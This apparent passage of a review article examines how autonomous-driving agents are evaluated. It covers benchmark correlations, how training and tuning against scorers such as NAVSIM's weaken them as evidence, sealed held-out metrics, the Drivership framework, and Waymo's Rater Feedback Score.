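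These correlations are probably higher than an evaluator of camera-based agents should expect. The planners received exact maps and positions, so the comparison didn't test the synthetic images. NAVSIM's score is closely modelled on nuPlan's closed-loop score, which explains some of the agreement. The planners also ranged from sophisticated systems to ones that only held a constant speed, and agents that differ so much are easier to rank. Cao and colleagues chose settings such as σ² partly by how well the results matched nuPlan on the same planners.

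Aich and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the PDM Score and the Driving Score among their TransFuser variants in CARLA. It was at least 0.08 lower than the correlation for their uncertainty-weighted error, so about 0.61 or lower. They suspect that the PDM Score's assumptions about how other road users react are too generous. The variants shared one basic design, so differences between architectures can't explain the lower figure.

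In the results of Gao and colleagues, the PDM Score and the AlpaSim score are even negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.6 across the six agents that have both. DrivoR had a PDM Score of 93.7, close to the human drivers' 94.8, but scored zero in 217 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. This comparison is biased against the PDM Score, because the two best agents in AlpaSim had trained there and the others had not. Among the four agents not trained in AlpaSim, AutoVLA, WA-JEPA and DrivoR rank in the same order on both tests, and only openpilot changes its position relative to them.

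Closed-loop tests can also rank the same agents differently. Across all seven agents, the AlpaSim ranking correlates at 0.71 with the ranking on Odyssey, another simulator with rebuilt scenes, but only at 0.21 with the ranking on HUGSIM. These numbers are rough because there are so few agents, and training in AlpaSim affects them too. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat results from any one simulator as the ground truth for judging other tests. None of these comparisons includes full-size cars on public roads.

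### Matching the test to the purpose

A test that needs fewer resources is sometimes just as good. Topan and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that triggers without cause. Replaying recorded sensor data takes far fewer resources than simulation and is enough to find these false alarms, because the trigger itself is the failure. To test whether a car avoids collisions when it turns across oncoming traffic, they recommend a closed-loop simulator with realistic images and other cars that respond. Yang and colleagues note that closed-loop tests also suit agents that learn from the results of their own driving.

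For most purposes, an evaluator will need more than one test. It is sensible to start with the test that needs the fewest resources but can still show the failure in question, then repeat a sample of the cases in a test that needs more.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Other road users | Images | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding false alarms | Replay of recordings | As recorded | Real | Everything that happens after the alarm |
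| Screening many versions of an agent | NAVSIM, one stage | As recorded | Real | Drift, recovery, other drivers' reactions |
| Checking recovery from small deviations | NAVSIM, two stages | Cars react by a formula | Real, then synthetic | Errors that build up over longer drives |
| Testing complete short routes and interaction | Bench2Drive | React by the simulator's rules | Game engine | Failures on real images |
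| Testing a finished agent without retraining it | HUGSIM or AlpaSim | As recorded in the AlpaSim test above | Rebuilt from recordings | Reactions in replayed traffic, effects of poor images |
| Testing emergency reactions | NeuroNCAP, then a test track | One vehicle or dummy on a fixed course | Rebuilt, then real | Needless braking, behaviour in busy traffic |
| Checking brakes, tyres and sensors together | Test track | On a fixed course | Real | Situations outside the script |
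| Checking simulated results against traffic | Public road | Real | Real | Rare accidents, differences between agents on identical scenes |

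## Keeping the metrics out of training and tuning

A score becomes weaker evidence of good driving once developers use it to build the agent. Many leading agents on NAVSIM learned from the benchmark's scorer, and some developers also used it to tune settings or choose which version to report. Evaluators need to know how developers used the scorer before comparing results, because two agents may have reached the same score in very different ways.

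### Why optimisation weakens a metric

Let M = Q + E be an agent's score, where Q is the quality of its driving and E covers everything else that moves the score, such as labelling errors, arbitrary thresholds and flaws in the simulator. Assume that Q and E vary independently across agents and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. An agent that scores m points above average then has an expected advantage in quality of

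m · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If both standard deviations are 3 points, a 10-point lead corresponds on average to driving that is 5 points better. If developers then start to optimise for M, some of the changes they keep may improve the driving, while others may only exploit flaws in the metric. If this doubles σ_E to 6 points, the same lead corresponds on average to driving that is only 2 points better. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

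Optimising for a metric can also make the driving worse. NAVSIM fails a plan that leads to a collision within 0.9 seconds, but a margin of one second scores the same as a margin of ten. Every extra metre of progress, however, raises the score. The best-scoring plan therefore often drives as far as it can while keeping the margin just above 0.9 seconds.

Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they built their agent FlowR2A. High-scoring plans tended to lie at the edge of what the safety checks allow. When the researchers asked an early version for higher scores, it drove more aggressively, broke safety constraints and scored lower.

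### Learning from the scorer

Hydra-MDP was an early agent that learned to imitate NAVSIM's scorer. Li and colleagues describe an agent that chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths. For each training scene, the developers simulate the paths using the other road users' actual movements and record the resulting sub-scores. The network learns to predict these sub-scores from sensor data alone. In the test, it picks the path with the best predicted scores.

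Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 on NAVSIM. With the same image network, VADv2, an earlier agent with a list of the same length, scored 80.9. Other papers report scores of 86.2 and 89.3 for VADv2, so it is hard to tell how much the simulated sub-scores contributed to Hydra-MDP's result.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, an agent in which one network part proposes paths and another scores them. The first part learns only from human driving. The second learns to predict NAVSIM's sub-scores, and its training does not affect the first. DrivoR got 80.1 points on validation scenes with a single proposed path, which leaves the scorer nothing to choose from, and 90.0 with 64 proposals. The gain of nearly ten points therefore came from having several human-like paths and a learned copy of the benchmark's scorer to choose among them.

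FlowR2A reverses the direction of learning by training its network to produce a path that would earn a given set of scores in a given scene. Li and colleagues paired each of about 103,000 training scenes with 8,192 paths, for some 840 million combinations. In the test, they give the network very high scores as input. When they trained it with the total score alone, a single proposal got 84.5 points. Adding the sub-scores raised this to 86.7, and also showing the network when a danger arose along a path raised it to 89.4. The complete agent, which generates 60 proposals and picks one with a learned scorer, reached 92.8.

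FlowR2A's results also contain a held-out metric, apparently unplanned. The extended score of NAVSIM's second version has nine checks, and Li and colleagues used eight of them in training. The ninth, extended comfort, penalises abrupt changes between successive plans. FlowR2A had the highest total in its comparison, 88.9, but the lowest extended comfort, 65.2, against 70.9 to 87.2 for the other agents. Li and colleagues explain that their scorer judges each frame separately, so nothing keeps successive plans consistent. This is only one case, and steady plans may be harder for any agent that generates its paths from random noise, but an evaluator would expect this pattern from an agent optimised on the other eight checks.

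The score can also serve directly as a reward, as in *Adaptive-WAM* (Ang, Yang and Wang, 2026), which trained an agent first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM evaluator's score. The average over ten training runs rose from 86.56 to 90.62. The network that processes the images stayed frozen during the second stage, so the four-point gain came from planning differently with the same view of the scene. Some of the gain may be better driving and some a closer fit to the scorer, but the NAVSIM score can't separate the two.

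### Tuning and choosing versions

Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark without retraining it. DrivoR combines its predicted sub-scores with weights that its developers can change. They kept the official weights for NAVSIM's first version, but the supplement to *Driving on Registers* shows that they changed every weight except the one for comfort for the second version. The exponents on the collision and drivable-area predictions changed most, rising from 1 to 10 and 13, respectively.

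A larger exponent makes the agent avoid paths with uncertain predictions. If the network gives a path a 95% chance of passing the collision check, the factor is 0.95 with an exponent of 1 and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 with an exponent of 10. With the new weights, DrivoR did better on safety and comfort but made less progress.

Kirby and colleagues checked the new weights on seven validation scenes that overlap with the test set. They disclose this and report that the benchmark's creators approved it, but the result no longer comes from fully held-out data.

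DrivoR was also trained differently for the two versions of the benchmark. Adding a faster variant of the human path as a second training target raised the PDM Score from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered the extended score on the seven scenes from 39.4 to 37.8. Longer training also improved the first score and lowered the second, so DrivoR was trained for 25 rounds for the first version and 10 for the second. Its published results on the two versions, 93.7 and 48.3 without extra synthetic data, therefore come from two differently trained agents.

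Picking the best version on the test set is a more serious problem. In *S²Planner*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected a version of their agent by its score on NAVSIM's test scenes, which was 88.03. They call this figure exploratory and warn that it is not an unbiased estimate. If 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will on average be 0.56 points above the true level. S²Planner is 0.07 points behind DiffusionDrive, and Lu and colleagues say that with such a small difference, repeated runs are needed to tell which agent is better.

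Some developers have used the scorer during the test itself. The supplement to *Driving on Registers* lists four agents whose developers scored all the proposed paths against the recorded outcome and reported the best one. This raised AutoVLA's score from 89.1 to 92.1 and DriveVLA-W0's from 90.2 to 93.0. EvaDrive and TransDiffuser reached 94.9. The practice violates NAVSIM's protocol. A car on the road could not do it, because it would need to know where all other road users will be in four seconds.

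### Beating the human driver's score

The human drivers in NAVSIM's standard test score 94.8. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5 for its camera-based agent and lists an earlier agent, DriveZero-Scale, at 95.3.

| Driver | Collision check | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 98.9 | 99.5 | 92.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
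| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| DrivoR with extra synthetic data | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

The human drivers have perfect safety marks because NAVSIM excludes scenes in which the human scored below 80. A collision or leaving the road limits the score to 50, and failing the time-to-collision check limits it to 58, so no scene with one of these failures remains. Almost all the points the human drivers lose are for progress, where they fall 12.5 points short of full marks. Progress has a weight of 5/12, so this lowers their overall score by 5.2 points. An agent can beat them only by covering more ground in four seconds than they did.

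TerraTransfer++ did this with smaller safety margins. Its extra progress earned it 9.4 × 5/12 = 3.9 points, and its failures on the time-to-collision check lost it 7.8 × 5/12 = 3.3. The human drivers lost no marks on the collision check, while TerraTransfer++ lost as many as an agent that hits another road user in about 130 of the 12,146 scenes.

The agent's published averages for progress, time to collision and comfort give a total of about 95.4 before any deduction for collisions, so the reported 95.5 seems slightly too high. In any case, leads of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

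A score above 94.8 shows that an agent can plan mostly safe paths from camera images in scenes where keeping the same speed and direction usually fails, but not that it drives better than a person. To get closer to 100, an agent has to drive even farther than people chose to in the same situations. For evaluating safety, the separate checks are more useful here than the total score.

### Ending a route early

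A developer can also raise a score just by studying the formula, as teams did when they ended runs early under CARLA's old Driving Score. The following model shows why ending runs early raised the score. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

Suppose infractions occur at random at a rate of r per kilometre, and each multiplies the score by p. After x kilometres, the number of infractions n follows a Poisson distribution with mean rx, so the expected penalty factor is

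E[pⁿ] = Σₙ e^(−rx) · (rx)ⁿ/n! · pⁿ = e^(−r(1−p)x)

On a route of L kilometres, an agent that stops after x kilometres can expect a score of

S(x) = 100 · (x/L) · e^(−r(1−p)x)

The derivative is zero when r(1−p)x = 1, so the best stopping point is x = 1/(r(1−p)), unless the route ends before that.

On a 10-kilometre route, an agent that hits another vehicle every two kilometres on average (r = 0.5, p = 0.6) maximises its expected score by stopping at 5 kilometres. Its expected score is 18.4 if it stops there and 13.5 if it finishes. A slightly better agent, with r = 0.45, has an expected score of 16.5 if it completes the route, so it would rank below the worse agent that stopped halfway.

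Stopping early helps only agents that drive badly. In this example, it helps only if the agent would hit more than 2.5 vehicles on the full route.

CARLA's new formula removes the incentive to stop early as long as infractions come at a steady rate. The same agent would now score 21.8 on average by stopping at 5 kilometres and 25.7 by finishing. For an infraction with a coefficient of 1, the highest in CARLA, the expected score is 100 · (1 − e^(−rx))/(rL), which always rises with x. An agent can still gain by stopping if it can tell that the rest of the route is much harder than the part it has driven.

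An evaluator who also reports infractions per kilometre would have noticed the trick of stopping early under the old formula. The agent commits 0.5 infractions per kilometre whether or not it finishes, so stopping early does not make it look safer.

### Tests outside the training

To find out whether optimisation has improved an agent's driving, an evaluator can run the agent on a test that played no part in its development. Published tests meant to be independent often overlap with the training in some way, so the evaluator needs to check each one.

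Kirby and colleagues tested DrivoR on HUGSIM without training it there. HUGSIM's score combines route completion with four checks, which cover collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort. The streets and images were new to DrivoR, but it had already learned to predict all four checks.

DrivoR scored 35.7 out of 100, against 23.7 for LTF, an older agent that learned by imitation, and led at all four difficulty levels. At least some of what DrivoR learned from NAVSIM's scorer seems to carry over, though its newer image network may also explain part of the lead. DrivoR's NAVSIM score was near-human, but it completed only about half of the average HUGSIM route and scored zero in half of the scenes in Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim test.

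GIGAFLOW, which Apple published in 2025, trains by self-play, without human recordings or benchmark scorers. One network controls all the cars in a simplified simulator and improves by driving among copies of itself. Xiong and colleagues trained TerraTransfer++ in a similar way, keeping most of GIGAFLOW's reward and adding only a penalty for changing lanes too often. The reward includes terms for reaching a goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort and keeping to the lane. It doesn't include any benchmark's formula, but a test that counts collisions still measures something both projects trained for.

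The simulator draws new weights for this reward for every car in every run and gives them to the network as input, which makes it harder to fit an agent to a single formula. The weight on collisions, for example, can be anywhere from 0 to 3. The network learns a range of driving styles as a result. Developers still have to choose one style for a test, and choosing it by benchmark score would make the metric part of the tuning.

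The self-play agent drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, but it received exact positions and maps. Xiong and colleagues then trained camera-based agents to reproduce its decisions. The tests differ in how fully they are held out.

On NAVSIM, the PDM Score is not held out of training. To prepare the training data, the researchers generated 16 plans per scene and kept the one that scored best on collisions, time to collision and progress combined. These are three of the five checks in the PDM Score.

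The HUGSIM result has a different kind of overlap, because the training data included 300,000 images rendered from the test scenes, in addition to 1.83 million real frames from nuPlan. On the part of HUGSIM built from nuScenes recordings, the agent scored 0.574 without these images and 0.636 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rival, ECO, scored 0.452. The images of the test scenes therefore account for about a third of the agent's lead, but it also beat ECO without them.

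HUGSIM normally scores an agent's planned path, but TerraTransfer++'s driving agent produces only one action at a time, so Xiong and colleagues also wrote a version of the scorer that scores the actual drive. For HUGSIM's own scorer, they supplied an artificial plan that takes one step and then brakes gently, which guarantees a full comfort score. Their agent ranked first overall with both scorers.

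HUGSIM's hardest level would be a bad target for optimisation, because an agent tuned on it could easily become reckless. In some of its scenarios, other cars hit the ego vehicle whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that accelerating straight ahead without ever reacting scores 0.227 at this level, more than any agent that does react. TerraTransfer++ scored 0.162, partly because it waits for oncoming cars.

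The self-play agent also scored 0.632 on a test from a 2023 Waymo challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, against 0.722 for a reference based on recorded driving. Nothing in the agent's reward refers to human behaviour, so this test comes closest to a held-out metric. It may still overlap somewhat with the reward, because half of the score that Cornelisse criticised in such a Waymo challenge depends on collisions and road departures.

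### Why developers should still train against collisions

Developers should still use safety metrics in training. Leaving out collisions to give an evaluator a metric the car wasn't trained on would make the test cleaner, but it would probably make the car more dangerous.

The evidence supports training on outcomes. Xiong and colleagues compared imitation with learning from the self-play agent, using the same frames and the same amount of computation. On the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, the imitation agent scored 0.206 and the agent that learned from the self-play agent scored 0.574. The difference is large, though the researchers ran this comparison themselves and a better imitation method might narrow it. Sural and Rajkumar's changes to DiffusionDrive also aimed directly at collisions and road departures, and they nearly halved the number of scenes with a score of zero.

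A safety metric can be held out even if every good developer trains agents to avoid collisions, because there are many ways to measure whether an agent avoids them, and developers can pursue the goal without access to all of them. In the simple model from the beginning of this section, let M′ = Q + E′ be a held-out metric whose flaws E′ are unrelated to those of M. Exploiting the flaws in M does not raise M′, so if an agent leads by 10 points on M, its expected lead on M′ is its expected lead in quality, which was 5 points before optimisation and 2 points after.

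A second metric is a useful check only if its flaws are unrelated to those of the metric used in training. Two scores that use the same faulty object labels, or that both rely on the assumption that other cars will keep their speed, can rise together without any improvement in driving. The second metric should use a different formula and, where possible, different data. For an agent trained on NAVSIM's time-to-collision check, an evaluator might measure post-encroachment time at junctions, which doesn't depend on projecting the car's motion in a straight line.

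New scenarios matter as much as new formulas. An agent may have learned to stop for pedestrians only at the crossings in its training data, and applying a different safety formula to those crossings would not reveal that it fails elsewhere. It is best to test the two changes separately at first, so the evaluator can tell which one caused a drop in performance.

### A procedure for sealed metrics

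An evaluator can first ask each developer to declare the losses and rewards, any scorer whose output the network learned to predict, the settings they tuned and the scenes they used for tuning. The developer should also state how many versions they compared, how they chose between them and whether the training data included any images of the test scenes. The evaluator can then decide which metrics count as held out for each agent.

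Before any agent runs, the evaluator chooses additional metrics and routes and keeps them secret from the developers. The routes should be on streets that appear in none of the training data. To prove that they did not choose the metrics after seeing the results, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the files defining the metrics and routes before the runs, then release the files afterwards. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the files.

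Limiting submissions is necessary even if the metrics stay secret, because the developer learns something from each returned score. With the same standard deviation of 0.3 points as before, the highest-scoring of five equally good versions will appear, on average, 0.35 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of a hundred 0.75 points better. A developer can do most of the selection on public validation scenes and submit only a few versions to the sealed test.

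The evaluator then reports the gap between optimised and held-out results. Suppose a new version of an agent cuts failures on NAVSIM's time-to-collision check by 50%, from 60 to 30 per thousand scenes, but cuts dangerously short post-encroachment times on sealed routes by only 10%, from 40 to 36 per thousand. This does not prove that the developer exploited the check, because the sealed metric may respond less to any improvement. The evaluator can run two versions of another agent, whose developers optimised for neither metric, to see how much the two metrics normally change together.

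Published results already contain similar gaps. In the first stage of NAVSIM's second version, which starts from the human driver's position, TerraTransfer++ leads DriveZero-Scale 89.1 to 82.3. In the second stage, which starts from shifted positions, it trails 66.5 to 69.1. The combined scores, 59.4 and 57.1, don't show this reversal. Xiong and colleagues themselves name recovery from such positions as a weakness.

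Sealed metrics don't stay useful forever. NAVSIM's second version added checks in 2025, and by 2026 FlowR2A had trained on eight of that version's nine checks. An evaluator should therefore release old metrics on a fixed schedule and replace them with new ones.

Releasing the metrics also lets outsiders find mistakes. Kirby and colleagues found inconsistent acceleration limits and a wrongly calculated heading in HUGSIM's public code. On NAVSIM's second version, DrivoR trailed an agent called ZTRS by 45.3 to 45.5. After the organisers fixed an error in the scorer, DrivoR led by 48.3 to 48.1.

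If the evaluator stores the motion of all road users from every test, they can calculate new metrics for old agents. This keeps results comparable when the metrics change, and it lets the evaluator test an agent with a metric that did not exist when its developers trained it.

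## Making a score reflect what people expect

A metric can reward driving that people dislike even if the evaluator keeps it out of training. For example, NAVSIM's progress check can deduct points when an agent lets a pedestrian cross first. To find out whether a score matches what people want from a car, the evaluator has to ask them or have them judge examples of driving. People's answers differ, partly because the same manoeuvre affects them in different ways.

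### Whose expectations

Suppose a driverless taxi has to turn from a side street across a busy main road with no traffic lights. It can wait at the line for a wide gap, which may take two minutes, or edge forward until an approaching driver slows down and lets it in.

The passenger may well prefer edging into the main road, as long as the car doesn't stop abruptly halfway. The taxi's owner gains from a shorter trip but pays for any damage. The approaching driver had priority and has to brake, and a cyclist in the same position would be at greater risk. Someone queuing behind the taxi wants it to go. The wider public may care mostly about crashes and blocked streets across the whole fleet. The law usually requires a car joining a main road to give way, so edging may be an offence even if everyone at the junction considers it normal.

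A score made up of progress and comfort mainly reflects the interests of the passenger and the owner. NAVSIM's first version can't measure the interests of an approaching driver, because its other cars never brake for the agent.

Such conflicts also occur in real traffic. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who spent six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo with three people inside. The car would not drive off while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. One passenger said that riders deserve more safety than that. A car that pulled away might have hit the attacker or a bystander, so staying put would score better on a collision metric. Passengers also disagree with each other. Another rider, whose car was surrounded by five people on e-bikes, felt safer than he would have with a human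 driver, partly because the car's cameras were recording.

### What drivers do and what they ought to do

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what drivers will do, based on experience, while normative expectations are beliefs about what they ought to do. The paper adds furtherance expectations, which concern what drivers could do to improve traffic beyond its present state.

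A minor collision on a motorway illustrates three kinds of expectation. People may have an empirical expectation that the other driver will flee. The normative expectation is that both drivers will pull onto the hard shoulder. The furtherance expectation is that both will leave at the next exit and stop there, which would be safer because a stationary car on the shoulder can cause a second crash. It could become a normative expectation if enough people adopted it.

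The Drivership framework defines good driving as meeting a society's shared normative expectations, as far as physics and technology allow. An average car needs about 40 metres to stop from 97 km/h, and the cited record is 26 metres, so expecting a car to stop within 23 metres would be unreasonable. Drivership also puts safety before courtesy, so good driving can be discourteous but not unsafe.

The distinction between empirical and normative expectations matters for any metric that uses recorded drivers as its standard. On the Waymo challenge for realistic simulated traffic, Cornelisse compared an agent that copied recorded drivers exactly with one that took the same paths but never registered a collision or left the road. The second agent scored 0.72, lower than the first, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The first agent's advantage probably came mostly from reproducing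 labelling errors in the recordings. Similarly, EPDMS does not penalise an agent for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke.

An agent can also surprise people without doing anything wrong. In WTOP's *Could driverless car service make women feel safer calling a ride* (2026), a rider noticed that her Waymo did not brake for a turning vehicle, although most drivers would have. The Waymo never came close to the other vehicle, and it is hard to name a rule or custom that it violated.

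Four of the seven main authors listed on *Introducing Drivership* worked at Waymo, which has a commercial interest in how people define good driving. Under the paper's framework, a risk can count as reasonable if the car drove properly, even if a severe collision followed. This seems right for a car hit from behind at a red light. In less clear cases, the result depends on who decides what proper driving is, and a company that decides this for its own cars has an obvious reason to be lenient. *Introducing Drivership* describes the framework as groundwork for later research. It supplies a vocabulary but no weights or thresholds for an evaluator to use in a score.

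### Failures without a crash

Waymo's cars have about 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that a lower crash rate is only a starting point. He writes that a car that drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine has failed at safety even if nobody gets hurt. There is a strong case for counting such events, because children may step out from behind the bus on another day, and people waiting for the fire engine may suffer harm that vehicle crash records don't include.

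Koopman also objects to looking only at totals. In a deliberately extreme example, he imagines that automated cars reduce annual road deaths in the United States from about 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects that the public would reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved. The example shows that people care about who bears a risk and whether the car was breaking a rule at the time.

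Data on actual incidents are harder to interpret. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district also has some of the most frequent emergency call-outs in the country, which may explain much of the concentration. An evaluator would need the number of incidents per call-out to tell whether the cars behave worse there. Residents may still object to the total, whatever its cause.

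Koopman proposes a set of constraints, all of which a car must meet, instead of one weighted score. Among other things, the car should have a crash record no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid shifting risk onto an identifiable group, obey road rules unless there is good reason not to, and never drive in a way that would be negligent in a person. Doing better on one constraint can't make up for failing another, so shorter trips could never offset blocking fire engines.

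Constraints still require judgement, because somebody has to set the thresholds. If the limit is one illegal pass of a school bus per million miles, a car with 0.9 is acceptable and a car with 1.1 is not, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. Constraints also can't rank two cars that both meet them. It therefore makes sense to use constraints for failures that people refuse to trade off and a score for the rest.

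In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue that evaluators should also count riders' personal safety. The two, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish road safety, which concerns how the car moves, from "community safety", which concerns the riders and the people the car passes. A ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything, as it did for the passengers trapped by the attacker.

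Waymo presents personal safety as one of its advantages. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* cites company data in which over half of female riders said Waymo improved their sense of personal safety. These riders chose to use the service, and the figure appeared alongside an advertising campaign, so it is weak evidence about women in general. According to the article, a human driver might also notice an attack outside the car and intervene.

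Some of this depends on the service, such as how quickly support staff answer, and an evaluator shouldn't credit or blame the driving agent for it. Other parts are driving behaviour. An evaluator can measure how far from the requested address the car stops, whether it lets people out into traffic, and how long it stays stopped when somebody blocks its way.

### How much safer people say a car must be

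Researchers have also asked people directly how safe a self-driving car should be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite work by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that the car would have to be a hundred times as safe for the risk to be broadly acceptable. Koopman and Widen contrast this with a report arguing that a car only 10% better than human drivers should already be on the road.

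The United States has roughly one traffic death per 74 million miles driven. A car 10% safer would average one per 82 million miles. Four to five times as safe means one per 300 to 370 million miles, and a hundred times as safe means one per 7.4 billion. The choice between "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" changes the requirement by a factor of 20 to 25.

Other questions show similar effects. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues mention a survey in which 19% of respondents considered hands-free phone calls at the wheel dangerous, but 42% supported a law against them. The two questions would give very different estimates of how many people object to these calls.

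The comparison in the question may also be vague. "As safe as a human driver" could mean an average driver, a sober one or the respondent, and it could refer to different roads. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A car four times as safe as drivers on the most dangerous type would still be slightly more dangerous than drivers on the safest.

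These surveys suggest that many people want a clear improvement over human drivers, but an evaluator shouldn't use them to set how many times safer than a human driver an agent must be. Nobody has much experience of telling a risk of one in 300 million from one in 7 billion. People are probably better at judging a specific piece of driving, such as whether a car should have waited for a cyclist.

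### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score is based on judgements of this kind. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 4,021 recorded clips of rare situations, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. Raters first mark the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths, and a filter usually cuts these to fewer than twelve. The raters pick three paths, at least one of which must be good driving, and grade them.

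Every path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a violation concerning safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. If a path has several faults, they can deduct more at their discretion. If raters used only these fixed deductions, a path whose only fault is a near-miss would score 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and hesitates, though many people would consider the near-miss much worse.

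The score compares the agent's planned path with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. For each rated path, it is

score = s · 0.1^max(0, max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1)

Here s is the raters' grade, Δ_long and Δ_lat are the agent's distances from the rated path along and across the direction of travel, and τ_long and τ_lat are the permitted distances. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At lower speeds they shrink, to as little as half. At each of these two times, the agent gets its best score against the three rated paths. The two scores are averaged, and anything below 4 counts as 4.

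Suppose the best path has a grade of 10, the other two are far away, and the speed is 6.2 m/s, which reduces the limits to three quarters. After three seconds, the agent is 3.9 metres ahead of the best path, which is 1.3 times the limit of 3 metres, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.3 = 5.0. After five seconds, it is within the limit and gets 10. Its score for the scene is 7.5, so being 90 centimetres outside the limit at one of the two times lowers the score by a quarter.

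Because the minimum score is 4, very different paths can get the same score. A right turn scores 4 when every rated path turns left, and so does a path that closely follows a rated path with a grade of 1. The raters judged only the three example paths, and the formula extends their judgement to other paths by distance alone, so an unusual but safe path can also score 4 if it is far from all three.

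Descriptions of the score also differ. Xu and colleagues use the best result from the three paths, but *NTR* (2026) uses the grade of the nearest path. Suppose an agent travelling at 11 m/s is between two paths, 0.8 metres from one with grade 9 and 0.4 metres from one with grade 5. It is within the three-second limit of both, so it gets 9 under the first description and 5 under the second. Before comparing published scores, an evaluator should check that they all come from Waymo's official scorer.

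To validate the Rater Feedback Score, Xu and colleagues made a series of changes to an agent that should help it in rare situations, such as adding cameras. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether new raters would agree with the score. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, the score was only loosely related to average displacement error. One agent had among the lowest errors but scored lower than most others.

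An agent called Poutine scored 7.986 after reinforcement learning with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. AutoVLA, a similar agent whose reward was displacement error, scored 7.556. The two also differed in training data, so the reward explains only part of the gap. Because Poutine was trained on the score, the score was no longer a held-out metric for it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists results of 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published a year later. The best agents' scores remain close together, on a scale whose lower part the scorer doesn't use.

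### Comparing rule-based scores with human preferences

Song, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *DriveCritic* whether EPDMS gives higher scores to the driving people prefer. They noticed that the human drivers in NAVSIM's standard test averaged only 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress. In many of the scenes where the drivers lost points, they had good reasons, such as moving over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle.

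The researchers paired the human driver's path with an alternative from a fixed list. In 663 test pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In another 503, only progress differed. An annotator chose the better path in each pair, and the researchers checked how often automatic judges made the same choice.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
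| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, without further training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path (calculated from the published counts) | 78.2% |

EPDMS did worse than a coin toss, but Song and colleagues had picked scenes where they expected it to disagree with people. The result therefore doesn't show how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary scenes.

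The weights explain part of the disagreement. EPDMS gives progress a weight of 5 and lane keeping a weight of 2, so leaving the lane lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. Suppose a driver moves over to pass a stopped car and scores 0.95 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. An alternative path stays in the lane and scores 0.60 for progress and 1 for lane keeping. If both pass every other check, the driver's path gets 13.75/16 = 0.86 and the alternative gets 14/16 = 0.88, although a person who can see the stopped car would probably prefer the driver's path.

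Song and colleagues' formula leaves out the official score's allowance for human rule-breaking. With the allowance, neither path in this example would lose points for leaving the lane, and the driver's path would score higher because it makes more progress. The official score may therefore agree with the annotator more often than the 41.4% figure suggests.

The last row of the table also raises doubts about DriveCritic, which may have learned partly to recognise human driving instead of judging what suits the scene. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs and 304 of the 503 progress pairs. An evaluator who could recognise the human path and always chose it would therefore agree with the annotator in 912 of 1,166 cases, more often than DriveCritic did. In the lane-keeping pairs used for training, the researchers always labelled the human path as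 better.

One person, the paper's main author, set the standard and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether other people would agree. They also found that swapping the order of the two paths changed DriveCritic's choice in 18% of pairs, a serious flaw in a model used to compare paths.

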